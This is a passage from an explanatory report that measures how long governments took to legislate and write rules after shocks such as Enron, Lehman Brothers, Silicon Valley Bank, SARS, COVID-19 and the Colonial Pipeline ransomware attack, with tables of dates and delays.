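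The SEC Historical Society concludes that Enron alone would have led only to a modest law, probably Oxley's. This is a counterfactual claim, but the April vote supports it. If so, the figure of 240 days is misleading, because 205 of them passed before WorldCom's disclosure and the law came 35 days after it. Still, Congress could move that fast only because the committee had finished its bill the week before the disclosure, and it would have had no bill ready if a second scandal had broken in December 2001.

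Critics said the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, like the PATRIOT Act, was passed too quickly. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano called it "quack corporate governance", arguing that research available at the time gave little reason to expect several of its main provisions to work. Its most expensive requirement, an outside audit of each company's internal financial controls, applied to larger companies from late 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed it for small companies until the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted them in 2010.

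### A rescue in 18 days and a reform in 674

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and lending between banks almost stopped. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend up to $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets, without review by the courts. Treasury staff had sketched plans for such a rescue that April, after another investment bank, Bear Stearns, nearly failed.

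The House rejected an expanded bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 778 points that day, its largest one-day point drop until then. Supporters added tax breaks and raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000, and the House passed the bill on 3 October by 263 votes to 171. Congress had given the Treasury secretary enough discretion to change the plan, and within two weeks he did, using the money to buy shares in banks before buying any troubled assets.

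In 2008, members of Congress could see the consequences of delay because the market reacted to their vote within minutes. The rescue also offered money to the companies it affected and set an end date for the spending. A reform law, by contrast, had to impose permanent duties on banks that could afford to lobby against them. It also had to move powers between agencies, the kind of change that had slowed the creation of the Department of Homeland Security.

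There was also no proposal ready. President Obama took office in January 2009, and his Treasury published its plan on 17 June, 275 days after Lehman failed. The House passed a bill in December and the Senate passed another in May 2010, after a year in which health insurance had taken up much of Congress's time. In April 2010 the SEC had sued the bank Goldman Sachs, alleging that it misled investors about a mortgage product. The lawsuit embarrassed opponents of reform, and Republicans stopped blocking debate in the Senate twelve days later. But the House had already passed its bill, so the lawsuit was less decisive than the WorldCom scandal had been.

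The 2008 election probably mattered more to the passage of Dodd-Frank than anything that happened afterwards. It gave Democrats the presidency and large majorities in both chambers, and the law passed with very few Republican votes. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had little to do with it. Congress created the commission in May 2009, but it reported in January 2011, 190 days after Obama signed the law.

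### How long Dodd-Frank took to implement

Dodd-Frank set up a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole financial system and a bureau to protect consumers, gave the government a way to wind up large financial firms that were failing, and brought the derivatives market under regulation. Much of this depended on rules that agencies had yet to write, and the law firm Davis Polk counted about 400.

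The firm projected 49 final rules and 131 missed deadlines for the first anniversary, as reported in InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011). At three years, regulators had missed 172 of the 279 deadlines that had passed, according to Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013). The table also draws on InvestmentNews' *Dodd-Frank Act's 5th anniversary* and, for the sixth year, Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016). The last column gives the average yearly hazard rate since the previous count.

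| Years after signing | Rules required | Rules final | Share final | Yearly chance of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 400 | 49 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 398 | 158 | 39.7% | 17% |
| 5 | 390 | About 247 | 63.3% | 22% |
| 6 | 390 | 274 | 70.3% | 19% |
| 7 | 390 | 280 | 71.8% | 5% |

Regulators had finished half of the rules required by the Dodd-Frank Act about four years after it was signed, nearly six years after Lehman's failure. The work later almost stopped, which Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank's Seventh Anniversary* (2017) attributes to the election of Donald Trump, who had promised to "dismantle" the law. It reports that every financial regulator except the consumer bureau had paused. The 110 remaining rules probably also included the hardest ones. On the trend of the first six years, the agencies would have finished most of them by 2020.

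The percentages are approximate because Dodd-Frank contains no list of required rules, and Davis Polk calls counting them "more of an art than a science". The firm counted a joint rule once for each agency that had to adopt it, so a single document could meet several requirements. Companies may also have years to comply after a rule is final. Regulators adopted the Volcker rule, which stops banks from trading for their own profit, in December 2013, and most banks had until July 2015 to comply, five years after Dodd-Frank was signed.

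The best figure for the ten-year mark covers only the SEC. By July 2020 it had adopted final rules for 67 mandatory provisions, according to JD Supra's *Dodd-Frank's 10th Anniversary* (2020). The agency had described more than 90 such provisions, so it had finished less than three-quarters of them, close to the share for all agencies three years earlier.

Rules on bankers' and executives' pay were among the most delayed. The list of unfinished rules in BCLP's *Dodd-Frank's 10th Anniversary* (2020) includes two parts of section 956, which restricts pay schemes that encourage excessive risk at financial firms. Congress had wanted that rule within nine months, but six agencies had to agree on it, and after proposals in 2011 and 2016 they still had no final version in 2020. Four of the six proposed it again in 2024, without the SEC or the Federal Reserve.

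Another provision of the Dodd-Frank Act requires companies to recover bonuses they paid on the basis of incorrect accounts. Dunshee (2020), in *Dodd-Frank*, thought this was the remaining pay rule the SEC was most likely to adopt, and the SEC adopted it in October 2022. Companies needed a recovery policy by December 2023, more than thirteen years after the act passed and fifteen years after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

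Courts and Congress can also reverse a final rule. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to make oil and mining companies disclose what they pay to governments. The SEC adopted a rule in 2012, and a court threw it out the next year. The SEC adopted another in 2016, and Congress cancelled it in February 2017. A third rule followed in December 2020. A count of final rules taken between an adoption and its reversal would have included a rule that never applied.

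### The rollback of 2018

In May 2018, nearly eight years after Dodd-Frank, Trump signed a law that loosened it. The House had passed a much more sweeping bill the year before, which the Senate ignored. The new law had the support of some Senate Democrats and kept most of the 2010 system. It exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule. It also gave consumers free credit freezes in response to a cyber breach.

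The 2018 law's most important change was to raise the asset threshold for stricter Federal Reserve supervision from $50 billion, the level set by Dodd-Frank, to $250 billion. It also let the Fed choose which of the stricter standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. The Fed eased many of those standards in 2019.

Many supporters thought the $50 billion line had been too low from the start, and Barney Frank, who co-wrote the 2010 law, had said so. No shock prompted the change. The banks had asked for it for years, and the 2016 election gave them a president and a Congress willing to agree. Agencies had finished less than three-quarters of the original rules when the change passed, so Congress was relaxing the law before anyone had seen it working in full.

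### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, had about $50 billion in assets in 2017 and had lobbied for the higher threshold. By the end of 2022 it had over $200 billion, still below the new threshold. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold some of them at a loss. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

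Most of the deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. On 12 March the Treasury, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) used existing authority to guarantee all of them, as well as all deposits at Signature Bank in New York, which had just failed. The Fed also offered banks one-year loans secured by bonds valued at their original price.

Congress passed nothing comparable to Dodd-Frank. In June 2023 the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for a bill that would have let regulators recover pay from executives of failed banks, but the full Senate did not vote on it in that Congress. Wack's *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* (2026) reports that the deposit insurance limit was still $250,000 in September 2026. A July 2026 law changed the rules for deposits that banks obtain through brokers, but Cooley's *Key Financial Services Provisions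 in the ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) describes it as primarily a housing law.

The emergency action may partly explain why no reform law followed. Depositors lost nothing and there was no recession, so the failure left few angry voters. The 2008 rescue did not prevent a reform law, but the economy was far worse then, and one party controlled both Congress and the White House from 2009. In 2023 each party controlled one chamber. The parties also disagreed about the cause. The Fed's own review, published seven weeks after the failure, attributed it to the bank's managers, weak supervision and the looser rules that followed the 2018 law. Many Republicans accepted the first two explanations but rejected the third, because supervisors had seen some of the bank's problems and done little about them.

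The agencies could still write rules without Congress. In July 2023 they proposed a large package of rules on capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The package carried out the last part of Basel III, an international agreement made in response to the 2008 crisis, so most of it was not a response to Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In August they proposed requiring banks with at least $100 billion in assets to keep a minimum amount of long-term debt. They cited the recent failures, but according to the OCC (2023), which regulates national banks, the proposal goes back to a notice from October 2022, five months before the first failure.

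Banks campaigned hard against the capital package. The 2023 version would have raised requirements by about 16 per cent, and a softer version outlined in 2024 by 9 per cent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). New leaders withdrew the plan, and on 19 March 2026 the agencies issued three different proposals. The Federal Reserve expects them to reduce capital modestly overall, according to its *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026).

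One part of the 2026 proposals responds to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Most banks with less than $700 billion in assets can ignore unrealised losses on their bonds when they calculate capital. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would require banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion to count most of these losses, after a five-year transition. Quartz reports that the Fed linked this change to the stress at regional banks in 2023. The proposal came 1,105 days after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

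The change would have caught only part of the problem, because it concerns bonds that a bank classes as available for sale, and Silicon Valley Bank classed most of its bonds as held to maturity. At the end of 2022 it had unrealised losses of about $2.5 billion on its available-for-sale bonds and $15 billion on its held-to-maturity bonds, against roughly $16 billion of equity.

On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote on the Basel rules for larger banks by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The March version set no compliance date (Bautzer and Wilkes 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). The requirement to count unrealised losses is in a separate proposal, which may take longer. Even if the agencies adopt it at once, a five-year transition would run until about the end of 2031, almost nine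 years after the failure.

Regulators have already begun to reverse some of the response. In June 2024 the FDIC strengthened the requirements for the plans that large banks must prepare in case they fail. Two years later it proposed to cut those requirements sharply, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026).

### Europe's banking union

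The European Union also needed a second shock. After Lehman's failure, governments rescued their own banks, and in 2011 the EU opened a new banking authority to coordinate national supervisors without replacing them. By June 2012 Spain needed European loans to rescue its banks, and investors doubted whether the euro would survive.

On 29 June 2012 the leaders of the euro countries agreed to create a single bank supervisor, which Germany and others had demanded before a common fund could put money directly into banks. The European Treaties already allowed governments to give the European Central Bank supervisory tasks by unanimous agreement, so they did not need a treaty amendment, which every country would have had to ratify. The Council adopted the regulation on 15 October 2013, and the European Central Bank took over supervision in November 2014. The enactment lag is 473 days from the summit,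 or five years and one month from the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

A common system for closing failed banks became law in July 2014, and its fund took until the end of 2023 to fill. The European Commission proposed common deposit insurance in November 2015 to complete the EU's banking union. Ten years later governments still had not agreed, mainly because countries with stronger banks did not want to pay for failures elsewhere.

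## Pandemics and health-emergency rules

Governments responded to COVID-19 much as they had to the collapse of Lehman Brothers, approving money within weeks and new rules years later. The gap was wider for the pandemic because many of the rules needed international agreement. Congress passed its first COVID-19 spending law 36 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Governments adopted a treaty on future pandemics 64 months after the declaration, and no country can sign it yet.

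In the table, COVID-19 delays run from that declaration. Delays for SARS, a severe pneumonia that spread from southern China, run from WHO's global alert of 12 March 2003.

| Shock | Response | Date | Delay | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | Revised International Health Regulations adopted | 23 May 2005 | 803 days (26 months) | Binding regulations |
| | Revised regulations in force | 15 June 2007 | 1,556 days (51 months) | |
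| COVID-19 | US public health emergency | 31 January 2020 | 1 day | Existing authority |
| | First US spending law, $8.3 billion | 6 March 2020 | 36 days | Statute |
| | CARES Act, about $2 trillion | 27 March 2020 | 57 days | Statute |
| | Decision to start treaty talks | 1 December 2021 | 671 days | International decision |
| | US PREVENT Pandemics Act | 29 December 2022 | 1,064 days | Statute |
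| | Amended health regulations adopted | 1 June 2024 | 1,584 days (52 months) | Binding regulations |
| | WHO Pandemic Agreement adopted | 20 May 2025 | 1,937 days (64 months) | Treaty |
| | Amended regulations in force | 19 September 2025 | 2,059 days (68 months) | |
| | Pandemic Agreement in force | Not by early December 2026 | – | |

### SARS and the revision of 2005

The International Health Regulations are WHO's binding rules on how governments report outbreaks and how far they may restrict trade and travel. By the 1990s the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, the same diseases that governments had discussed at the first international sanitary conference in 1851, as Fidler (2005) recounts in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*. HIV/AIDS, one of the worst pandemics in history, was never added. Officials considered adding it but decided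 against it, partly because governments were already ignoring their existing duties under the regulations.

In May 1995 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, ordered a full revision of the regulations. The work moved slowly for almost eight years, until SARS. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) dates the first known case to 16 November 2002, in Guangdong province. China's health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths to WHO on 11 February 2003. Ten days later an infected doctor checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the disease to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. The existing regulations did not require China to report any of this, because SARS was not a listed disease. The outbreak ended that summer after killing fewer than 800 people.

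Fidler calls SARS the "tipping point" for the revision of the International Health Regulations. The new rules dropped the list of diseases and required governments to report any event that might become an international emergency. They also let WHO act on information from sources other than governments. WHO was already working this way in 2003, when software that scanned more than 950 news feeds gave some of the earliest alerts to the Guangdong outbreak. The revision was easier to agree on because much of it put existing practice into law.

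In the 26 months from alert to adoption, governments were finishing work they had begun ten years before, as with the Montreal Protocol. The new rules took effect 24 months after WHO formally notified its members. Governments then had until June 2012 to build the required laboratories and disease surveillance, and most missed that deadline.

### Emergency powers and money in 2020

Much of the early response to COVID-19 used powers that governments already had. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) activated its emergency structure on 7 January 2020, 23 days before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. On 31 January the US health secretary declared a public health emergency, and President Trump barred entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China.

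Britain could act quickly partly because of legal changes that followed SARS. Ministers ordered England's first lockdown in March 2020 under a 1984 public health law, which Parliament had rewritten in 2008, partly to carry out the revised health regulations. Parliament also passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, finishing 55 days after WHO's declaration. Officials had based the act on a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, written after a planning exercise in 2016. Most of its temporary powers were set to expire after two years.

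Congress had no such bill ready, but it could spend money without one. The first spending bill became law two days after its introduction. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress passed between March and mid-August 2020. It dates the introduction of the CARES Act to 24 January 2019, a year before the pandemic, because the Senate put the Act's text into an unrelated House tax bill introduced that day. Counting from that date would wrongly suggest that Congress needed 428 days to pass the Act.

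The eleven laws paid for testing, treatment and economic relief, or loosened the rules of existing programmes. According to DeLeo and colleagues, none tried to prevent a similar crisis. Between March and June 2020, members of Congress worked mostly from home and held only three series of votes, all on COVID-19. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that members therefore lost the informal contact through which they pick up ideas. The researchers expected Congress to reform public health once the pandemic receded, perhaps on the scale of the changes after September 11.

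The US Congress made only limited changes to pandemic preparedness law after Covid-19. In December 2022, it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of the annual spending bill. The act created a White House office for pandemic policy and made the head of the CDC subject to Senate confirmation, but negotiators dropped a plan for an independent inquiry like the 9/11 Commission. In September 2023, less than five months after the federal emergency ended, Congress let parts of the country's main pandemic preparedness law expire.

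### Two routes to international rules

WHO's members amended the health regulations while negotiating a new treaty, and finished the amendments a year before the treaty. The amendments also took effect far more easily, because they bind every member that does not object by a deadline, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it (South Centre, 2025). Members agreed the amendments on 1 June 2024, and WHO formally notified them on 19 September. According to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament, members then had ten months to object. The amendments took effect a year after the notification, a wait that members had shortened in 2022 from the two years set in the 2005 text.

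The amendments created a new category of "pandemic emergency" above the existing category of international emergency. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules* (2025). It had to refuse publicly to stay out, whereas a country can stay out of a treaty by doing nothing. Few other countries rejected the amendments.

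A special session of the Assembly created a negotiating body for the treaty on 1 December 2021, 22 months after the declaration. WHO's *World Health Assembly Special Session Wrap Up* (2021) set May 2024 as the date for a finished text. The negotiators missed that date and finished in April 2025, after 13 formal rounds by IISD's count. In May 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day. The United States had begun to leave WHO that January and took no part.

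The negotiators reached agreement by postponing the hardest part. Poorer countries want a guarantee that if they share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, they will receive some of the resulting vaccines and drugs. The agreement sets out this principle, and manufacturers who join the scheme would make a fifth of their output available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. But it leaves the details to an annex, and under the resolution in the World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025), countries cannot sign until the Assembly adopts the annex.

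Members missed the May 2026 deadline for the PABS annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement. WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that they needed more time, and the Assembly extended the talks to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026. In July the African countries and the European Union each presented a model for the system. According to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, the two models have much in common, including binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. They differ on who holds the samples and data, on what terms others can use them, and when a user begins to owe something in return. A further round in September ended without consensus. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, as Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. On 13 November members again committed to the May 2027 deadline,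 according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

A similar dispute took more than four years to settle. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments agreed on terms for sharing influenza viruses in May 2011.

Even after an annex is adopted, the Pandemic Agreement enters into force only 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it, according to WHO. The best precedent is WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed 40 ratifications and entered into force 21 months after its adoption in 2003. At that pace, if an annex is adopted in May 2027, the Pandemic Agreement would enter into force in early 2029, nine years after the declaration.

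Governments completed two Chernobyl conventions in five months. The pandemic treaty's slower progress cannot be explained by the lack of an established international body with experts or by less harm crossing borders, because such a body existed in 2020 and far more harm had crossed borders. Governments negotiating the Chernobyl conventions were asked to give warnings and had a draft to start from, whereas those negotiating the pandemic treaty were asked to provide vaccines and had almost no draft. These differences may also explain why governments responded to SARS with new rules in about half the time they took after COVID-19, which caused about 7 million reported deaths.

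### Panic and neglect

Public health experts often say that governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards, a cycle they call panic and neglect. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) reports similar complaints from speakers at a WHO meeting in May 2026. Mike Ryan, the former head of WHO's emergencies programme, said that health systems had often changed only after crises such as SARS and Ebola. Daniela Garone of Médecins Sans Frontières warned that relying on "reactive funding" limits preparedness.

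US emergency spending fits the first half of the claim, although the delays vary widely.

| Emergency | WHO declaration | First US emergency funding law | Amount | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 24 June 2009 | $7.7 billion | 60 days |
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 16 December 2014 | $5.4 billion | 130 days |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 29 September 2016 | $1.1 billion | 241 days |
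| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 6 March 2020 | $8.3 billion | 36 days |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | None | – | – |

None of the three other emergencies that WHO declared between 2009 and 2024 led to a special US funding law, so Congress passed such a law after only four of the eight declarations. Congress took longest to fund the Zika response because the parties fought over whether clinics run by Planned Parenthood, which also provides abortions, could receive any of the money. In the meantime, the Obama administration moved $589 million to it from other programmes, most of it left over from Ebola.

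The best evidence for the second half of the claim is the money that the federal government gives states and cities each year to prepare for health emergencies. The main CDC grant programme, which Congress expanded after the anthrax letters, received about $940 million in fiscal 2002 and about $675 million in fiscal 2020. After inflation, it had lost half its value by the time COVID-19 arrived. A companion programme for hospitals fell from about $515 million in 2003 to about $276 million in 2020. By fiscal 2024 the two programmes had risen to about $735 million and $305 million, an increase of about a tenth over four years in which prices rose by about a fifth. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on preparedness over up to a decade, but Congress never funded most of it.

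The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare. It started with about $2 billion in pledges, against an estimated funding shortfall of more than $10 billion a year.

Other spending fits the cycle of panic and neglect poorly. Civilian biodefence budgets held steady for years after 2001 without another large attack. In November 2005 President Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a bird flu pandemic, and within eight months Congress had approved about $6.1 billion. When he asked, the virus had killed fewer than a hundred people worldwide, none of them in the United States. Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed the administration over its lack of preparation, so foresight was probably not the only reason for the request. In December 2005 Congress also passed a law to protect vaccine makers from lawsuits, which the government later used for COVID-19. Neglect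 seems to have been worst for routine work by local health departments, while funding for vaccines and stockpiles held up better.

### When a slow emergency begins

The measured length of government delays after COVID-19 depends on the starting date, which is hard to fix because a pandemic becomes public gradually. The New York Times first reported the new virus on 6 January 2020, but widespread coverage began only in February and March. Officials in the United States knew of the virus at least a week before most of the public, whereas Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires policymakers and the public to learn of it almost simultaneously.

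DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, propose sorting emergencies by how quickly cases accumulate and how long the effects last. SARS was quick and short, much like the disasters for which Birkland designed his definition. Bird flu was gradual and long, which gave officials time to prepare. COVID-19 was quick and long, and such emergencies can open several policy windows. Different responses may be more likely in later windows, so an analyst who measures every response time from one date may mix reactions to the first deaths with reactions to vaccine shortages a year later.

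The same paper also tests how attention follows the number of cases, by counting mentions of several diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times for each quarter from 1995 to 2020. An increase of 1.7 million COVID-19 cases went with about 70 per cent more entries in the Congressional Record. An increase of 685 SARS cases went with 16 per cent more, and eight extra cases of bird flu with 32 per cent more. These percentages are the model's coefficients read directly, which probably understates the effect of COVID-19, since a coefficient of 0.7 in this type of model normally means a doubling. The result for bird flu suggests that fear of what a disease might do can draw attention long before many people fall ill. No particular number of cases would therefore work as a general starting point.

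The choice of start date matters greatly for the quick responses to COVID-19 and very little for the slow ones. The table gives the number of days from each possible start date.

| Possible start | Date | First US spending law | CARES Act | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China reports a cluster of cases | 31 December 2019 | 66 | 87 | 1,967 |
| First US case | 20 January 2020 | 46 | 67 | 1,947 |
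| WHO declaration | 30 January 2020 | 36 | 57 | 1,937 |
| US national emergency | 13 March 2020 | −7 | 14 | 1,894 |

The national declaration is the worst starting point for measuring how quickly a government acted, because the government chooses the date. President Trump declared a national emergency a week after signing the first spending law, so counting from the declaration gives a negative delay. Counting from the first case overstates the delay, because investigators often identify that case only much later. Nobody outside Guangdong could have reacted to the first SARS case on 16 November 2002, and counting from that date adds 116 days to the enactment lag.

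WHO's emergency declaration is public, has an exact date and is the same for every country. The 2005 regulations created it, so SARS never had one. Its timing also depends on the judgement of a committee, which split over COVID-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and waited another week. The delay was much longer for Ebola. Guinea's outbreak was public by 23 March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August. Congress took 130 days to provide money counting from the declaration, 268 days counting from 23 March, and 77 days counting from 30 September, when doctors diagnosed the first case in the United States.

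## Cyber breaches and security rules

After major cyber breaches became public, US agencies responded within days or weeks if they already had the power to give orders. New statutes took six to eleven months, and much of their text came from bills that predated the breach or served another purpose. Rules that carry out a statute can take far longer. The reporting rule that followed the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline was still unfinished in November 2026.

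### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut its 5,500-mile pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, paid about $4.4 million and needed nearly a week to restart. Drivers across the south-east emptied filling stations. The attack, its discovery and its disclosure all happened within about a day, so the starting date is clear.

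| Step | Date | Days from 7 May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First security directive for pipelines | 27 May 2021 | 20 |
| Second security directive | 20 July 2021 | 74 |
| House passes a reporting mandate in the defence bill | 23 September 2021 | 139 |
| Negotiators drop the mandate | 7 December 2021 | 214 |
| Senate passes a separate reporting bill | 1 March 2022 | 298 |
| Incident-reporting law signed | 15 March 2022 | 312 |
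| Proposed rule published | 4 April 2024 | 1,063 |
| Legal deadline for the final rule | 4 October 2025 | 1,611 |
| Final rule sent to the White House for review | 1 October 2026 | 1,973 |

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after September 11 to screen airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. Before the Colonial Pipeline attack, it had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines and did not track who followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). Its first directive, announced in TSA's *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators* (2021), required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence. They also had to keep a coordinator on call around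 the clock and review their defences within 30 days. The second directive required specific protections against ransomware and a recovery plan. The National Security Archive (2021) noted that its text was not public at first.

TSA got this power from the aviation security law of November 2001, which lets it issue emergency directives without public comment. A law passed after one shock thus gave TSA the authority to respond to another almost twenty years later. But TSA had never used the power to protect pipelines from hackers before the attack, so the attack clearly prompted the directives.

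Emergency directives are temporary, so TSA has had to keep renewing these. It rewrote the second one in 2022 after operators complained that it dictated methods that did not suit their equipment. Public comment might have caught this problem. The Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways since the attack. TSA proposed a permanent rule on 7 November 2024, three and a half years after the attack, and had not finished it by June 2026.

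### The reporting law

The idea of a reporting law predated the Colonial attack. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts that Congress set up in 2018, recommended one in March 2020, and its *CSC Legislative Proposals* (2022) includes it in a list of bills. In December 2020, the public learned that Russian hackers had broken into federal agencies through software from the company SolarWinds. The sponsors of the House bill cited both attacks in the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *The "Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act"* and argued that companies did not know when or why to involve the government. Colonial had contacted the FBI but not CISA, which heard about the attack from the FBI.

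The House added a reporting mandate to its annual defence bill in September 2021, but the final version left it out. The sponsors, Thompson and Clarke (2021), blamed Senate Republican leaders and said they had hoped to send the president a law by the first anniversary of the SolarWinds disclosure. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, attributes the stalled defence bill to a dispute over how the Senate should handle amendments. It also quotes a lobbyist for the mandate who said some senators thought it would burden business. Since the sponsors counted from SolarWinds, an analyst could fairly do the same, which would raise the enactment lag from 312 days to 457.

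On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Senate passed the reporting bill by voice vote as part of a larger package. Carpenter (2022), in *How Putin helped Congress rally behind cybersecurity legislation*, linked the bill's passage to the invasion. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's announcement, *Senate Passes Peters and Portman Landmark Legislative Package*, called the legislation urgent because Russia might retaliate against the United States for supporting Ukraine. Congress then put only the reporting provisions from the package into the yearly spending law, which President Biden signed on 15 March.

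This resembles the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley, where a second scandal broke just after a committee had finished its bill, but the invasion probably explains less than that scandal did. Both parties had backed the reporting bill since the autumn, and Congress had to pass a spending law in March anyway, so the bill might well have become law at about the same time without the invasion. The effect of the Colonial Pipeline attack is also hard to isolate. It gave the sponsors a familiar example, but it came after an earlier shock, when a proposal and a working group of legislators already existed.

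### Why the final rule is late

The 2022 law did not require companies to report anything until CISA wrote a rule. According to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), Congress allowed two years for a proposal and another 18 months for the final version. Even if CISA had met both deadlines, implementation would have taken about three and a half years. It published the proposal 20 days late and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. According to Poireault (2026), in *US*, officials then aimed for May 2026 and, when that date passed, for September. The rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

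The proposed rule is unusually broad, covering about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, from hospitals to dams, at an estimated cost to industry of $1.4 billion over eleven years. These organisations would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow the scope and align the rule with other reporting duties. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) mentions a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. President Trump took office between the proposal and the deadline, and the Congressional Research Service thought his orders to reduce regulation could delay the rule and change its scope.

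Two other agencies finished comparable rules sooner than CISA. The Coast Guard published cybersecurity rules for ships and ports on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The rules relied on a 2002 port security law, amended in 2018, and covered only companies the Coast Guard already regulated. The SEC proposed in March 2022 that listed companies tell investors about serious cyber incidents within four business days, and it adopted the rule 504 days later. CISA took 910 days to get from its proposal to White House review. Both faster agencies already had authority and a settled group of companies to regulate, while CISA had to decide whom its rule would cover.

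Most of the 316,000 organisations do not yet have to report incidents to CISA. Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies currently must, but pipeline and railway operators also report to it under TSA directives. White House reviews can normally last up to 90 days, which in this case would end on 30 December 2026, and a rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The reporting duties are therefore very unlikely to apply before 2027, almost five years after the law was signed.

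### SolarWinds, the personnel office and Equifax

| Breach and disclosure date | Response | Date | Delay | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, 4 June 2015 | Information-sharing law | 18 December 2015 | 197 days | House bills passed in 2012, 2013 and April 2015 |
| Equifax, 7 September 2017 | Law on free credit freezes | 24 May 2018 | 259 days | A campaign to loosen banking rules |
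| SolarWinds, 13 December 2020 | Order to disconnect the software | 13 December 2020 | Same day | A power granted in 2015 |
| | Sanctions on Russia | 15 April 2021 | 123 days | Existing authority |
| | Executive order on cybersecurity | 12 May 2021 | 150 days | Existing authority |

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in its updates, which customers began installing in March 2020. The operation became public nine months later, after the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network. The hackers had compromised at least nine federal agencies and 100 private organisations, according to The Hill's *Language requiring companies to report cyberattacks left out of defense bill*. On the day of disclosure, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion.

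President Biden issued his executive order five days after the Colonial pipeline attack, but officials had been drafting it since the winter, and it dealt mainly with federal networks and the software that the government buys. It told agencies to adopt encryption and multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password, and set up a board to investigate major incidents. The change of president took up some of the 150 days, since Biden took office 38 days after the disclosure. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the order's requirement that suppliers formally attest to secure development practices.

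The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, announced in June 2015 that hackers had taken data on about four million people. Five weeks later it disclosed that they had also copied the background-check files of 21.5 million. US officials linked the theft to China. In December Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack with the government or each other.

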